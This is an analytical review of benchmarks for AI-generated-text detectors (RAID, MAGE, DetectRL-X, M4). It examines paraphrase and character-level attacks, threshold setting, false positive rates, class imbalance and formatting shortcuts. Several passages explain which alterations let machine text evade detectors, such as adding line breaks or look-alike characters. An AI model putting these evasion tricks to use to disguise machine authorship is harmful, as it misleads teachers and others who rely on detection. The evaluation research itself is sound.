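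Synonym substitution instead lowers the scores of likelihood-based detectors. Binoculars falls to 43.5%, Fast-DetectGPT from 73.6% to 34.0%, and GLTR from 62.6% to 31.2%, presumably because the substituted words are less predictable than the generator's original ones.

Binoculars performs about as well on paraphrased text as on unaltered text, possibly because two effects cancel out. Paraphrasing could make ordinary machine text harder for it to detect, while making text generated with a repetition penalty easier to detect. This is a guess, because RAID doesn't break down its published results for altered texts by decoding setting.

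### MAGE's paraphrased human texts

RAID's paraphrase scores cover machine-written texts that a second machine reworded, so labeling them machine-written is uncontroversial. In its eighth setting, MAGE also gives that label to reworded human texts.

Longformer's AUROC falls from 0.94 on the GPT-4 test set to 0.75 once the paraphrases are added. *MAGE* presents this as a weakness to paraphrasing attacks, but some of the paraphrases are of human text, and a student who asks a chatbot to reword their own essay isn't hiding a machine's authorship. The lower score depends both on whether Longformer still recognises GPT-4's text after rewording and on whether it flags reworded human text.

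*MAGE* does not score the two kinds of paraphrase separately or give their shares, so separating them takes an assumption. Suppose that the texts labelled "machine" are one third GPT-4 originals, one third paraphrases of those, and one third paraphrases of human texts. AUROC is an average over pairs of texts, so the overall figure is the mean of the AUROCs for the three groups, each measured against the untouched human texts:

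$$\frac{0.94 + a + h}{3} = 0.75,$$

where $a$ is the AUROC for paraphrased GPT-4 text and $h$ the AUROC for paraphrased human text.

If we also assume that rewording barely changes a human text's score, Longformer's scores don't separate reworded human texts from untouched ones, so $h$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.81. On these figures, about two thirds of the fall comes from labeling reworded human texts "machine". If they were labeled "human", the AUROC would be about 0.88.

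The remaining third is still a real loss, and it looks larger at a stricter threshold. *MAGE* reports results after resetting the threshold so that Longformer recognises 88.8% of the human texts. Its recall on the "machine" class then drops from 84.1% to 37.1% when the paraphrases are added. If the set has three equal groups, the GPT-4 originals account for 28 of those 37 points. Longformer then caught at most 27% of the GPT-4 paraphrases, even assuming that every other text it caught was one of them. If the set instead has no GPT-4 originals and equal numbers of the two kinds of paraphrase, Longformer caught at most 74% of the GPT-4 paraphrases, which is below 84.1%.

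Paraphrasing did help GPT-4's text evade detection, though the drop from 0.94 to 0.75 is a poor measure of how much it helped. A university that forbids any machine wording could use the 0.75 as it stands, but one that allows students to polish their own work would want a score computed with machine-paraphrased human writing labelled as human, which nobody has published.

### Cleaning the input and preparing for known changes

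A short program can reverse several of RAID's alterations without any information about who wrote the text. It can delete invisible characters, collapse double spaces and replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, so that the text the detector scores is almost identical to the original.

GPTZero probably does some cleaning of this kind. Its detection rate is 66.2% for each of four alterations (look-alike characters, invisible spaces, extra spaces and extra paragraph breaks), and a detector that did not clean the text first would probably get different rates. Its rate falls ten points when capitals are changed, so it does not seem to correct those.

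In the 2025 shared task on RAID, which Dugan and colleagues organised, Pangram's detector cleaned all incoming text. It caught 99.3% of the unaltered texts and also 99.3% of those with invisible spaces, extra spaces, extra breaks or changed capitals. The team 1-800-SHARED-TASKS neither cleaned its input nor trained on altered texts. Its better entry caught 57.1% of the unaltered texts, 50.6% of the paraphrases and only 3.0% of the texts with look-alike characters.

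A low score on look-alike characters therefore mainly shows that a detector lacks a step to clean the text, which its makers could add without improving its ability to recognise machine writing. The failure still matters to anyone using the detector today, but it differs from missing a paraphrase, because no simple program can recover the original words of a paraphrased text.

Teams in the shared task had the code for all eleven alterations, so they could alter any training text in the same way. Dugan and colleagues wanted to know whether a single detector could withstand a known set of changes. The best two systems, from Leidos and Pangram, could. Each detected 97.7% of machine-generated texts at a false positive rate of 5%. That figure seems to include the unaltered texts. Over the eleven alterations alone, Leidos averaged 97.6% and Pangram 97.5%.

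| System | Unaltered | Look-alike characters | Invisible spaces | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos, best on altered texts | 99.3% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 98.6% | 92.3% |
| Leidos, best on unaltered texts | 99.4% | 93.6% | 84.2% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 91.9% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| USTC-BUPT, RoBERTa-large | 98.1% | 84.5% | 67.1% | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| ALERT, best entry | 91.8% | 68.5% | 46.8% | 87.3% | 57.7% |

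On unaltered texts, the scores in the top four rows are within about a point of one another. Inserting invisible spaces widens that range to 32 points. Leidos won on both unaltered and altered texts, but with different entries. Paraphrasing lowers ALERT's score by 34 points, as one might expect, since ALERT compares writing styles and paraphrasing changes them.

Deleting articles ("a", "an" and "the") lowered the leading entries' scores by less than one point, compared with 23 points for the RoBERTa detector in 2024. Synonym substitution and paraphrasing were harder to handle, with detection rates averaging about 61% across all systems, compared with 69.5% on unaltered texts. Dugan and colleagues point out that these two alterations replace information in the text, so cleaning can't undo them and a detector has to learn what the reworded text looks like.

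Some of that learning may carry over to other texts. *WaveDetect* compares the same detector trained on a basic version of RAID and on the full set, which adds the altered copies and more decoding settings. Training on the full set raised AUROC from 0.836 to 0.979 on RAID, and from 0.826 to 0.956 on medical and legal texts, which the detector had not been trained on.

The fuller training lowered AUROC on newer generators, from 0.854 to 0.815 on versions of GPT-4o and from 0.877 to 0.818 on versions of Claude Sonnet. *WaveDetect* suggests that training on altered texts blurs the distinction between human and machine writing. But the fuller training set also included additional decoding settings and was much larger, so the altered texts, the decoding settings or the size could explain the gains and losses.

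### Alterations in eight languages

DetectRL, a 2024 benchmark with about 235,000 texts, includes paraphrases and character-level noise. Like RAID's main test, it is in English. Its successor, DetectRL-X, covers eight languages and has eight kinds of alteration, which Wu and colleagues chose because they work in all of those languages. Four are forms of paraphrase, including translation into another language and back. The other four insert, replace or delete characters, or add invisible ones.

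The table gives macro-F1 for the two-label task, where a detector that gives every text the same label scores about 33%. Biscope is a third detector that Wu and colleagues class with the trained ones.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrases | Character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 99.95% | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| mDeBERTa | 99.96% | 73.4% | 98.3% |
| Biscope | 92.9% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
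| GECScore | 83.2% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2% | 42.9% | 30.9% |

The two fine-tuned classifiers' scores barely change when characters are altered but fall by more than 20 points on paraphrased text. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, mDeBERTa scores only 63.9% on paraphrases. GECScore does no better on character changes than a detector that always gives the same answer, because it treats mistakes as a sign of a human writer and these changes add mistakes to machine texts.

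Wu and colleagues report that character changes lower the scores of three trained detectors by an average of 13.1 points, but nearly all of this drop comes from Biscope, which loses 35 points while the other two lose about two each.

The type of alteration affected detectors' scores more than the language did. Across four representative detectors, average scores ranged from 39% for one type of paraphrasing model to 58% for translating the text and back again, a gap of 19 points. The gap between the easiest language, Chinese, and the hardest, Russian, was less than six points. Both the 39% and the 58% are for forms of paraphrase, and RAID uses only one paraphraser, so its "paraphrase" scores might be quite different with another.

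Adding a third label for human text that a model has refined made the task harder almost everywhere, but mDeBERTa's score on paraphrased texts rose from 73.4% to 85.3%. The training examples for the third label were texts that a model had reworded, which may have helped mDeBERTa recognize rewording.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A public list of alterations is better at exposing a detector's weaknesses than at ruling them out. Originality missed nine in ten texts with look-alike characters, so the version that Dugan and colleagues tested certainly had that weakness. When a detector passes, its makers may have improved it in general or may have prepared it for the eleven alterations on the list, as the shared task invited them to. Public benchmarks have the same overfitting problem with generators, but it is probably worse with alterations because the programs that make them are public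 too.

The assumption of a single try also flatters detectors whose users are less restricted. A detection rate of 97.7% means that 2.3% of texts get through. If someone could check ten versions of a text, and each had an independent 2.3% chance, the probability that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.977^{10} \approx 0.21.$$

Versions of the same text aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, since a person who sees each score can learn from it. Neither RAID nor DetectRL-X measures this. Dugan and colleagues concluded from RAID that fooling an unknown detector would be difficult because detectors fail in different ways, and that people might respond by working out what a detector was trained on or by querying it repeatedly.

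RAID also lacks the most ordinary kind of alteration, revision by hand, since programs made all eleven of its alterations. It includes no text from generators that were asked to write in a way that is hard to detect. In their report on the shared task, Dugan and colleagues expect such requests to be common and recommend that future tests focus on them and on a range of the paraphrasing tools sold for making text sound human.

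A competition can avoid using a fixed list of alterations. In a 2024 competition called Voight-Kampff, some teams built detectors and others built datasets meant to defeat them, so the detectors faced alterations that their makers had not chosen. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.961, but it only had to pick out the human text from each pair, which is easier than judging one text alone, as a teacher has to.

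## Sample size, class balance and the choice of threshold

RAID has far more texts than HC3, M4 and MAGE combined, but fewer human texts than any of them. Its size comes from multiplication. Dugan and colleagues took 14,971 human texts and kept 34 machine-written outputs for each, which gives

$$14{,}971 \times 34 = 509{,}014$$

machine texts. Every text, human or machine, then appears in its original form and in eleven altered copies, so the total is

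$$(509{,}014 + 14{,}971) \times 12 = 6{,}287{,}820.$$

Each human text and its offshoots therefore account for 420 of the texts in RAID.

### How much the copies add

Those 420 texts are not 420 independent pieces of evidence. If a detector misses a machine-written film review, it will usually miss the copy with British spelling too, because nearly all the words are the same. Different generators' recipes for one dish also have a lot in common. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If $n$ texts come in groups of $m$, and a detector's results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then

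$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If detection results for texts generated from the same source have a correlation of 0.1, RAID's 509,014 unaltered machine texts estimate the average detection rate about as precisely as 118,000 independent texts would. The equivalent number falls to 14,971 if the correlation is 1.

Whether the texts are independent matters when results are close. In the 2025 shared task, Leidos beat Pangram by 99.4% to 99.3% on 54,400 machine texts, which came from only 1,600 titles. The standard error of the 99.4% is somewhere between 0.03 points, if all the texts were independent, and 0.19 points, if the detector always caught or missed all the texts for a title together. A lead of 0.1 points might reflect a real difference at the low end of that range, but at the high end it could easily be due to chance.

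Only a benchmark's human texts can show how often a detector makes false accusations. Including another open model in RAID would add 59,884 machine texts, or 718,608 with altered copies, but the FPR would still be based on the same 14,971 human texts. Altering the human texts doesn't solve this, because twelve versions of one person's film review are no substitute for reviews by twelve people. MAGE has 154,078 human texts, about ten times as many as RAID.

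### Ten human texts per domain

RAID's test set has 200 human texts in each domain, so an FPR of 5% means that ten of them score above the threshold. If the 200 are a random sample of the domain, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 0.015.$$

The threshold's true FPR on new human texts from the same domain could easily be from about 2% to 8%. The range for the average FPR across all eight domains is narrower, at about 4% to 6%.

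This uncertainty also affects detection rates, because the highest-scoring human texts set the threshold. In the 2024 results, which used about 2,000 human poems, GLTR caught 34.8% of the machine-written poems. In the shared task, Dugan and colleagues ran GLTR on the test set, which had 200 human poems, and it caught 18.2%. Its rate on book summaries was nearly the same in both (74.0% and 71.9%). The machine-written poems differed too, but the threshold's dependence on ten poems probably explains much of the gap.

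Some detection rates are uncertain even with more human texts. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from the HART benchmark and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the texts 2,000 times. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.77. Its detection rate at an FPR of 5% was 15.2%, with an interval from 8.3% to 24.3%. Many machine texts probably scored close to the threshold, so a small shift in it changed many verdicts. Binoculars caught 85.8% of the machine texts, with an interval only about three points wide.

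The stricter the FPR limit, the fewer human texts determine the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, RAID's thresholds depend on two human texts per domain. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that three training runs of the same detector, differing only in random seed, had detection rates up to 10.68 points apart at that FPR on RAID's hidden test, so a five-point lead could come from the choice of seed. In a separate check with five seeds, average recall varied by only about 0.75 points either way.

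This test set is too small to verify an FPR of 0.1%. Each domain has 200 human texts, so the lowest measurable rate above zero is 0.5%. Even a detector with a true FPR of 1% has a 13% chance of flagging none of them ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). If a detector flags none of $n$ human texts, its true FPR could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for one domain and 0.19% for all 1,600 human texts. Showing that an FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.01%, the rate that Hans and colleagues use, takes about 30,000.

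### When machine texts outnumber human ones

Dugan and colleagues say RAID has roughly 40 machine texts for every human one, although the counts give exactly 34. Either ratio makes accuracy misleading. The table shows the accuracy a detector would get on each whole collection by calling every text machine-written.

| | Machine share | Accuracy | F1 (machine class) | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
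| HC3 | 35% | 35% | 0.52 | 50% |
| MAGE | 66% | 66% | 0.79 | 50% |
| M4 | 76% | 76% | 0.86 | 50% |
| RAID | 97% | 97% | 0.99 | 50% |

About 97% of RAID's texts are machine-written, so a detector that labels every text as machine-written has an accuracy of about 97%. A detector that catches 80% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of the human texts has an accuracy of only 80.4%. Testers can avoid this problem by using equal numbers of human and machine texts, as *MAGE* does in its test sets.

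In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) varied the share of machine texts in a sample from MAGE. F1 rose with that share, while AUROC and detection rates at a fixed false positive rate stayed about the same. On one of their seven test sets, labelling every text as machine-written gave a higher F1 than many real detectors.

Dugan and colleagues rejected AUROC for the shared task because of the class imbalance, but Stowe and Patil's result suggests that imbalance is the wrong reason. AUROC compares pairs of one human and one machine text, so the ratio of human to machine texts doesn't affect it. A better reason to reject AUROC is that it also counts performance at false positive rates too high for anyone to accept.

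The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on the proportions of human and machine text. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.927 for a RoBERTa detector on Wikipedia text, with three machine texts for every human one. Guessing would score about 0.75 on that mix, so 0.927 is less impressive than it looks.

Imbalance can also affect training. Stowe and Patil trained RoBERTa on 10,000 texts drawn at random from RAID. The model detected 91% of the machine texts across their test sets, but it classified only 4% of essays by pupils aged 11 to 17 as human. If the training sample kept RAID's proportions, fewer than 300 of the 10,000 texts were human, which would explain much of this result.

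### What a positive verdict means

The share of machine texts also determines how often a flag is right. If $\pi$ is the share of machine texts among those a detector checks, and TPR is its detection rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{machine} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \times \pi}{\text{TPR} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \pi)}.$$

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and a school uses it on 1,000 essays, 20 of which are machine-written. The detector flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 human essays, so only 16 of the 65 flags (25%) are correct. The next table compares this detector with one that has a lower detection rate but an FPR of 0.1%.

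| Share of machine texts | Flags that are right (TPR 80%, FPR 5%) | Flags that are right (TPR 60%, FPR 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, as in RAID | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| 2% | 24.6% | 92.4% |

On RAID's own mix of texts, almost every flag from either detector would be correct, but that result doesn't apply to a school where few students cheat. Sampling error adds to the school's uncertainty. If the 5% false positive rate came from 200 human texts and the true rate is somewhere between 2% and 8%, the share of correct flags at the school is between 45% (at a 2% rate) and 17% (at 8%).

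A school rarely knows its own $\pi$, but it can calculate how often a flag would be right over a plausible range of values. With the first detector, a flag is usually wrong when $\pi$ is 2% and usually right when it is 10%.

### Where the threshold comes from

RAID sets a separate threshold for each detector and domain. The search starts at the average score of the domain's human texts and moves the threshold in steps, reversing direction and halving the step whenever it overshoots the target FPR. It stops when the FPR is within 0.05 points of the target, or after 50 steps. Every detector then has nearly the same FPR, whatever scale its scores use, so their detection rates can be compared.

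However, the human texts used to set the threshold are also the test texts. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* treats tuning a threshold on the test domain as an "oracle ceiling", an upper limit that needs information users won't have, and describes a threshold fixed beforehand on familiar data as more realistic.

Tang and colleagues measured how a detector's FPR changes when its threshold is applied to new data. They set each detector's threshold for an FPR of at most 5% on 2,000 human texts from GEN, one of their three collections, then kept it fixed. The table gives the FPRs for four likelihood-based detectors. TempTest uses how a text's probability changes with temperature, and CPD, the team's own detector, uses how much earlier context helps a model predict each token.

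| Detector | GEN, new texts | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| LRR | 4.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| TempTest | 5.1% | 23.3% | 9.9% |
| CPD | 3.8% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The false positive rate (FPR) on DetectRL-X ranged from 3.9% to 30.2% across the eight detectors tested. TempTest caught 53.8% of the machine texts in DetectRL-X with the threshold from GEN, but only 21.8% with a threshold that held the FPR on DetectRL-X to 5%. More than half of its detections with the GEN threshold therefore came from flagging more texts overall, both human and machine-written.

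A detector can keep a steady false positive rate and still miss most machine-written text. The plain likelihood detector kept its rate near 5% on all three collections, but at the same threshold it caught only 6.9% of the machine texts in DetectRL-X.

### Why RAID and MAGE disagree about new domains

*MAGE* applies a threshold set on familiar domains to a new one. With that threshold, Longformer's average recall was 68.40%, despite an AUROC of 0.93, because it flagged most of the human texts as machine-generated. Resetting the threshold using 0.1% of the data from the new domains, which meant four texts for one set of Reddit debates, raised average recall to 81.78%.

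MAGE averaged the thresholds of its ten classifiers, one for each omitted domain, and applied that average everywhere instead of fitting a threshold to each domain. This could only work so well if scores had shifted in the same direction in most domains. Averaging also explains how so few texts were enough, since a threshold based on only four texts would be very unreliable.

RAID's procedure would have hidden the original problem. A rough calculation shows what it would have reported for Longformer. Suppose that the scores of human and machine texts in a new domain form two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.93 then puts their centres about 2.09 standard deviations apart. The threshold for an FPR of 5% is 1.64 standard deviations above the human centre, so the detection rate is

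$$\Phi(2.09 - 1.64) \approx 0.67,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre.

| Threshold | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar domains (*MAGE*) | 62% | 99% | 68% |
| Reset with 0.1% of the new data (*MAGE*) | 17% | 81% | 82% |
| Set for a 5% FPR, as in RAID (estimate) | 5% | 67% | 81% |

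Longformer appears to flag too many human texts as machine-written in the first row and to miss a third of machine texts in the last, but both rows are based on the same scores. A new domain shifted those scores upwards. *MAGE* counts the shift as false positives, while RAID's procedure removes it by moving the threshold. No threshold can fix the remaining overlap between human and machine scores. Under the same assumption, the best possible average recall is about 85%, so resetting the threshold recovered most of what was available.

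The first row is more useful to someone who must use a detector as it comes, and the last row to someone with plenty of human texts of the right kind. All RAID leaderboard results are of the kind in the last row. *DeBERTa-ConPara* tested detectors from the leaderboard with a fixed threshold on MAGE and two sets from HC3 Plus, an extension of HC3. One detector, ADAL, detects 96.3% of RAID's machine texts at an FPR of 5%, but its average recall on the other three sets was 55.3%. Both the texts and the method of setting the threshold changed, so the threshold may account for only part of the drop.

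*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets its thresholds on human-written calibration texts kept separate from the test texts. It reports the false positive rate achieved on the test texts, which may differ from the target rate.

### Detectors that cannot reach a low FPR

Some detectors have no threshold that gives the FPR a tester wants. When Dugan and colleagues tried ever lower FPRs on RAID, the lowest that ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, reached was 16.9%, compared with 0.88% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.62% for Originality. ZeroGPT's overall detection rate of 65.5% is therefore not comparable with the others, which are for an FPR of 5%, and the paper marks it with an asterisk.

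Tied scores can limit how far a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate (FPR). *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and on matching texts by four newer generators. GPTZero's FPR was 0.71%, about 14 texts, at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9. It evidently gave those 14 texts its highest score, which it also gave to nearly all the machine texts. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 14 would be above every score, so the detector would flag nothing.

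### Choosing a metric and capping false accusations

The choice of metric can decide which detector ranks first. Stowe and Patil ranked 15 publicly available detectors on seven test sets, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows the average ranks of three of them. DeTeCtive is a classifier, here trained on MAGE. "Tuned" means that they replaced the default threshold of 0.5 with one at which the detector makes both kinds of error equally often.

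| Metric | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon 7B) | DeTeCtive (MAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, threshold 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Recall, threshold 0.5 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Recall, tuned threshold | 1.0 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| F1, threshold 0.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| AUROC | 4.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 5.3 | 2.7 | 10.4 |

DeTeCtive had the best average rank of the 15 detectors on F1 but one of the worst on AUROC. Three of the seven test sets came from MAGE, which probably helped DeTeCtive. Changing only the threshold moved Binoculars from eleventh to first on recall. A default threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning for a detector whose score isn't a probability.

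Stowe and Patil recommend measuring the detection rate at a low FPR for student essays, where few texts may be machine-written and a false accusation is serious. They think F1 may be enough for spam. They also report detection rates at an FPR of 0.01%, but several of their test sets have about 5,000 human texts. In those sets, 0.01% is half a text, so the result is in effect the detection rate when no human text is flagged as machine-written.

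*Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) also concentrates on low false-positive rates, using a partial AUROC that counts only FPRs up to 1%. It measures calibration as well. If a detector is calibrated, nine in ten of the texts it scores at 0.9 are machine-written. Calibration doesn't carry over when the share of machine-written texts changes. A score of 0.9 that is correct on a balanced benchmark corresponds to a probability of about 16% where 2% of texts are machine-written.

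*NormDetect* (2026) set thresholds for four target false positive rates, then checked them on separate human documents. At least one detector stayed within the limit at the strictest target, 0.1%, but none did at the other three. The paper also compared detectors two at a time, after adjusting one threshold so that both flagged the same number of human texts. Without this adjustment, one detector's higher detection rate could be explained by a threshold that flags just one more human text.

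Jabarian and Imas propose that an organisation first set a policy cap, the highest FPR it will accept, and then choose the detector that misses the fewest AI-written texts under that cap. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4 texts that each detector missed.

| Cap on FPR | Pangram | Originality | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
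| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% |

Pangram leads at every cap on the false positive rate, but the order of Originality and GPTZero depends on the cap. Originality is better at 5% and GPTZero is far better at 1%, but GPTZero is useless at 0.5% because of its tied scores.

The sample of 1,992 human texts is too small to support the strictest row. A cap of 0.01% allows only 0.2 false positives, and Pangram and Originality each flagged one human text, a rate of 0.05%. The 0.5% cap again allows only about ten false positives. Because the cap applies to all the human texts together, those ten could all be restaurant reviews. The sample has only 100 restaurant reviews, so their FPR would then be 10%.

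Bayes' rule can turn an organisation's aim into a cap. If at least a share $q$ of its flags should be right, then

$$\text{FPR} \le \text{TPR} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If a detector catches 80% of machine-written essays and a school wants 95% of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate can be at most 0.47% when a tenth of the essays are machine-written and 0.09% when 2% are. To confirm that a detector meets the 0.09% limit, the school would need to test it on about 3,500 human-written essays like those of its own students, and the detector would have to flag none of them.

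## Clues left by the way the texts were collected

A benchmark can include many generators and domains and still contain a shortcut, which is a difference between the human and machine texts that comes from how someone collected them rather than from who wrote them. Suppose the benchmark's makers copy human articles from a website that puts two spaces after every full stop, and collect machine articles from twenty generators that put one. A one-line program that looks for double spaces would label every text correctly, and adding another generator that puts one space would not fix this.

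M4's paper abstracts contain a very similar clue. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that every human abstract contains a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine-generated ones.

### A classifier that ignores the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of English scientific text from six published resources. Six are abstracts and peer reviews from M4 and two competitions that built on its data, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and GenAI Content Detection Task 1. The other four come from IDMGSP (introductions to papers), GPABench2 (abstracts in computer science and in physics) and CHEAT (computer science abstracts).

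They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted measurements, on 27 features of each text:

- four of size, such as the number of words and the average sentence length
- four of word shape and variety, such as average word length and the share of words that occur only once
- ten rates of punctuation
- four of formatting: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes
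- five others, such as the rates of digits and capital letters

None of these identifies a word. "Protein" and "theorem" look the same to this classifier, since both have seven letters.

The researchers then normalised the formatting by replacing every line break and run of spaces with a single space and making quotation marks and dashes plain, and retrained the classifier. The table gives macro-F1 for both versions of this classifier and for one that counts words and word pairs, which normalising doesn't affect. The last two columns give the AUROC of the four formatting features alone and of length alone.

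| Collection | 27 features | 27 features, normalised | Word counts | Formatting alone | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.503 |
| M4 abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.635 |
| GenAI Task 1 abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.613 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.822 | 0.780 |
| IDMGSP introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.961 | 0.785 | 0.777 |
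| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 0.547 | 0.596 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.992 | 0.519 | 0.669 |

On M4's abstracts, the classifier that ignores words does better than the one that counts them, but not once the formatting is removed. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source, and their median line length of 76 characters is consistent with the old convention of 80 characters per line. The machine abstracts came straight from the generators, mostly as one unbroken block.

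GenAI Task 1 extended this data to twelve generators, up from five in the version of M4 that the audit used. The double-space clue had disappeared by then, with double spaces in 4.3% of human abstracts and 6.8% of machine ones. Line breaks remained a clue despite the added generators, appearing in 90.6% of human abstracts and 26.3% of machine ones.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy say that their simple classifier matches or beats the winners of the two competitions, but the comparison unfairly favors their classifier. It was trained and tested on abstracts from the same collection, while SemEval's winner had to classify an unfamiliar kind of writing.

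They also found that M4's 15,000 human abstracts include only about 3,000 distinct ones, each stored once for every generator. A random split can therefore put copies of one abstract in both the training and test sets. Keeping the copies together lowered the average macro-F1 of trained classifiers by less than 0.01, so the duplicates' main effect is to make the collection look larger than it is.

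### Whether detectors take the shortcut

A clue in the data can do harm only if it reaches the detector. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, while the tokeniser of DeBERTa-v3, a relative of RoBERTa, discards them. When both models were trained and tested on M4's abstracts, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.996 and DeBERTa 0.687.

The researchers concede that DeBERTa might simply have been badly tuned. But when they normalised the texts, RoBERTa's average on the three collections of abstracts fell by 0.225, to about 0.77, not far above DeBERTa's 0.72, so most of RoBERTa's lead came from spacing. Anyone who compared the two on the original texts would have concluded that RoBERTa was much better at recognising machine-written science.

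Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested detectors that others had released on machine texts whose formatting they had edited without changing a word. A program stripped the formatting, then broke the lines at lengths typical of the collection's human texts and added double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes as often as they appeared in those texts. A check confirmed that the letters and digits had not changed.

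Any edit might upset a detector, so they also made a placebo version of each text, using the same program but the formatting habits of the machine texts. Let $s(x)$ be a detector's score for a machine text, $s(x^H)$ its score with human formatting and $s(x^M)$ its score with the placebo. The average fall in score beyond the placebo is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \left[s(x) - s(x^H)\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum \left[s(x) - s(x^M)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left[s(x^M) - s(x^H)\right].$$

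The original score cancels out, leaving the difference in score between two versions of the same words. The researchers also measured reversed verdicts, the share of correctly identified machine texts that a detector called human after the edit, minus the same share for the placebo. The table gives the range across the three collections of abstracts, none of which any of the detectors had trained on.

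| Detector | Machine abstracts caught before editing | Correct verdicts reversed | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on HC3 | 32–44% | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 38–51% | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23–33% | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The edit reversed 42–58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, about twice the 20–27% given in the paper's abstract. The abstract's figures match the average fall in the detector's score. The 58% is for M4, where the detector had caught only 37% of the machine-written abstracts before the edit, so the reversals amount to about 21 in every 100 of them.

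Voznyuk and Grabovoy trust the fall in score more, because it covers every machine text. A weak detector may catch the texts whose formatting looks most machine-like, and human formatting would change those the most. Judged by the fall in score, RADAR does not rely on formatting at all, although the edit still reversed some of its verdicts.

Two of the other collections served as controls. IDMGSP has the opposite clue, since 24% of its machine introductions have line breaks and none of its human ones do. Giving an IDMGSP text the machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct verdicts, while giving it the human formatting reversed 7.9%. In CHEAT, where human and machine texts have similar formatting, changing the formatting made no clear difference. Both results are what one would expect if the detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human writer.

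RAID provides separate evidence for this. When Dugan and colleagues put paragraph breaks between about half the sentences of RAID's machine texts, the share that the HC3 detector caught fell from 44.8% to 5.2%. OpenAI's smaller RoBERTa detector lost only two percentage points from the added breaks but 14 from added spaces.

Formatting mostly causes detectors to miss machine text, not to flag human text. Breaking a chatbot's essay into short lines gives it a fair chance of getting past the HC3 detector. Giving correctly recognised human texts the machine formatting changed at most 2% of any detector's verdicts, so a writer is unlikely to be accused just for pasting an essay as one plain block.

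### Style, length and telltale phrases

Normalising hardly affects the results on GPABench2 and CHEAT. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, the strongest clue in both datasets is average word length, which no program can change without replacing words. They regard this as a real difference between how people and models write science, so a detector that uses it is working as intended. But all the machine text in both datasets comes from ChatGPT, and the detector may work less well on text from another generator that uses shorter words.

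It is harder to decide whether a difference in text length counts as style. In the English half of HC3, human answers average 142.5 words and ChatGPT's 198.1. Guo and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's long answers to its training on human feedback, which would make length part of its style. But the size and direction of the gap depend on which human texts a dataset includes. In the Chinese half, human answers to legal questions average 29 words and ChatGPT's 144, but on psychology the human answers average 255 and ChatGPT's 165. In RAID, where ChatGPT received only a title, its texts average 329 tokens and the human ones 378. A detector that learned from HC3 to associate longer texts with ChatGPT would be relying on a pattern that is reversed in RAID.

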